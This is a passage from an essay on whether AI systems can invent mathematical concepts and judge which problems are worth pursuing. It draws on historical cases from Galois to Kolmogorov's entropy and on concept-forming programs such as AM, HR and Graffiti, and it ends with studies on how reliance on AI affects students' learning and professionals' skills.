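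Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will excel at proving theorems and stay poor at everything else. Tao's verdict on machine exposition is "decidedly mixed", and like the First Proof referees, he finds it weakest on the steps that matter most. The Riemann guides suggest that machines can already do much of the drafting when a mathematician decides what needs explaining. Nobody has yet tested whether readers of the guides understand the proof. One test would be to give readers of different guides a related problem and see who can solve it.

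### Inventing concepts

Tao's stages describe work that begins once somebody has a statement to prove. Gangloff distinguishes four ways mathematicians come by the concepts in such statements.

Some concepts come from turning a human practice into an object of study, as when George Boole made an algebra out of reasoning with "and", "or" and "not". Others come from working on a hard problem. Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using roots solves equations of degree five, although some of these equations can be solved this way. Évariste Galois explained which ones by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions, and his work led to group theory. Mathematicians also form concepts to connect distant fields, as in the theorem that links the algebra and the geometry of knots.

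Gangloff's remaining route is to borrow from the sciences, and his main example is entropy. In the 1950s nobody knew whether an endless series of fair coin tosses was, in a certain technical sense, the same system as an endless series of throws of a fair three-sided die. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai borrowed entropy from physics to settle such questions. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a throw of the die has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the systems differ. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that systems of this kind are the same whenever their entropies are equal. For example, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits of entropy, as do five outcomes with chances 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, so the two systems are the same.

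Gangloff argues that current AI systems search for objects of a kind someone has already specified, such as a larger cap set, whereas Galois and Kolmogorov had to decide what kind of object to look for. More computing power makes a search more thorough but doesn't change its target, so Gangloff expects such inventions to stay out of reach of current designs. He gives Gerhard Frey's work on Fermat's Last Theorem as another example. Frey imagined a counterexample aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and used it to write down the curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ), which would have had impossible properties and was not on any existing list of candidates.

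He calls this a bet he could lose, and says it would count against him if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved valuable. When he wrote in August, nearly all the major results that machines had found on their own were examples or counterexamples, and he took that pattern as evidence. Since then machines have proved general statements such as Valiant's conjecture, and the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros. The pattern no longer holds, but a general theorem doesn't require a new category of object. Mathematicians had used theta lifts for decades before Claude chained them together, and the "bizarre code" in the Unique Games proof is a new member of a family that specialists already studied.

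Gangloff also suggests that a real concept is usually short and lets mathematicians prove results they couldn't reach before. A proof that took 17 million lines doesn't look like the product of the right concepts, and Alpöge agrees. He thinks any real difficulty shows that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". Machines can evidently get a long way with existing concepts, perhaps further than anyone expected. But Axiom's quick extension of the method is a sign that someone may yet extract a reusable idea from the proof.

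### Programs that form concepts

Programs have been forming mathematical concepts since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's program AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and several hundred rules of thumb for varying them and judging which were interesting. It arrived at whole numbers, multiplication, primes and Goldbach's conjecture, but then produced little more of interest. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained that AM's success depended partly on the choice of programming language. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that these changes often produced sensible concepts.

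In the late 1990s Simon Colton's program HR, which he named after Hardy and Ramanujan, reached a concept that was new to Colton: whole numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 8 has four divisors, 9 has three and 12 has six. Every odd number of this kind is a perfect square. Its number of divisors must be odd, because it divides an odd number. Only squares have an odd number of divisors, because the divisors of any other number come in pairs, like 3 and 5 for 15. Colton then found that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had defined the same numbers in 1990. HR had reached a concept that people thought worth defining, but it is a minor one compared with groups or entropy.

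In 2026, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues tried to get a system of agents to rediscover a deeper concept, homology. For simple solids, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2, as in a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a picture frame with square bars, the result is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Homology explains the difference by counting independent loops on a surface that don't enclose a patch of it. A cube has no such loops, while a frame has two, one around the opening and one around a bar, and each lowers the total by 1. The researchers gave the agents data on such solids and knowledge of linear algebra. The agents recovered homology by making conjectures, trying to prove them and using the outcomes to choose what to look at next.

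This is evidence that the interplay of guess, proof and counterexample can lead a machine to a major concept. But the researchers knew the concept was there to find, and they supplied the solids and the algebra that reveal it. Euler and his successors had to notice that solids with holes were worth examining.

### Taste in problems

Taste is the judgement that a question is worth the effort, and programs have had rules for that too. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposed inequalities about networks. It conjectured that the average distance between points in a connected network never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no two linked. In a chain of four points, the average distance is about 1.7, and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung thought the conjecture interesting enough to prove, and published her proof in 1988. Fajtlowicz later gave Graffiti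 a filter that kept a new inequality only if every known network obeyed it and it gave a sharper limit than all the earlier ones for at least one network.

A learned system might acquire taste the way AlphaZero acquired its value estimates, but its feedback would be slower and less reliable. A chess game ends within hours, while it can take decades to find out whether a concept was fruitful. Citations come sooner, but they measure fashion as well as merit. Taste therefore meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition poorly, in people as well as machines. Mathematicians remember the problems that led somewhere and forget most of the others, so their record at choosing problems is probably less impressive than it looks.

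Machines have so far worked mainly on questions that people chose. Riemann posed his hypothesis, Erdős wrote the problems in Bloom's collection, and Alpöge chose the simplified setting that pointed him to his proof. Gangloff reports that Gowers, who experimented with the leading systems over the summer, came to a similar view in August. He thought that the systems searched more broadly than any mathematician but were no better at judging what to discard.

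In an essay that McBurnett quotes, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT predict that AI will also enlarge "the space in which new questions can be asked". Etingof discloses that he consults part-time for Anthropic.

People may also keep the final say on which problems are interesting because of what mathematics is for. If its purpose is human understanding, as Thurston and the medallists hold, an interesting problem is one that people would gain by understanding. A machine could learn to predict what mathematicians will find interesting, perhaps better than they can themselves, but its predictions would be right only if mathematicians did find those problems interesting. Under this definition, people have a role whether or not they are good at it. Someone who cares only about which statements are true, as Nguyen sometimes seems to, has no reason to accept the definition.

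### If people stop struggling with proofs

Kish Bar-On and Friedman (2026), in *Rethinking Mathematical Intuition in the Age of AI*, argue that AI changes the role of human intuition without abolishing it. Mathematicians have mostly used intuition to anticipate results, but they argue it will increasingly be used afterwards, to interpret, reconstruct and criticise results and fit them into what mathematicians know. The work on the Riemann proof fits this description well. Alpöge's feeling that the proof would get shorter was a judgement about a finished argument, and Rubinstein had to decide which parts of 17 million lines a reader should see first.

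It is less clear where the next generation would get such judgement. Mathematicians acquire it largely by trying to prove things and failing. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven, starting with cubes. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, 7, 19, 37 and 61, and looked for a reason why none was itself a cube. The differences between those, 12, 18 and 24, went up by 6 each time. He later found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always ends at the constant n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). The attempt failed, but he learned a lot from it. A child with the same question can now get a correct answer, with a proof, in seconds.

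The medallists make the same point about older students, whose supervisors often give them problems mainly to develop their skills. In an interview with 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Brown University, calls language models too strong a temptation for people who ought to be working through frustration. He adds that a student who gets one answer easily loses the chance to see a problem from several sides. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers until he understood how Bourgain thought, and he would restrict AI quite tightly in the training of young mathematicians.

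These are the opinions of experienced people, but there is also experimental evidence. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld answers raised practice scores by 127%, and students who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

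Skilled professionals may lose ability too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of examinations. After some months of using AI in part of their work, their rate in examinations without it was 22%. The study compared two periods, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

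Go offers a more hopeful example. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed millions of moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 and reported in 2023 that the players' decisions improved markedly after programs surpassed them. The players also tried more new moves, and they did better even when they weren't copying a program's choices. But professional Go players must compete without programs, so they have a strong reason to develop their own judgement from what they learn from them. Research mathematicians face no such rule, and those who can ask a program for a proof may never need to develop the intuition to find it themselves.
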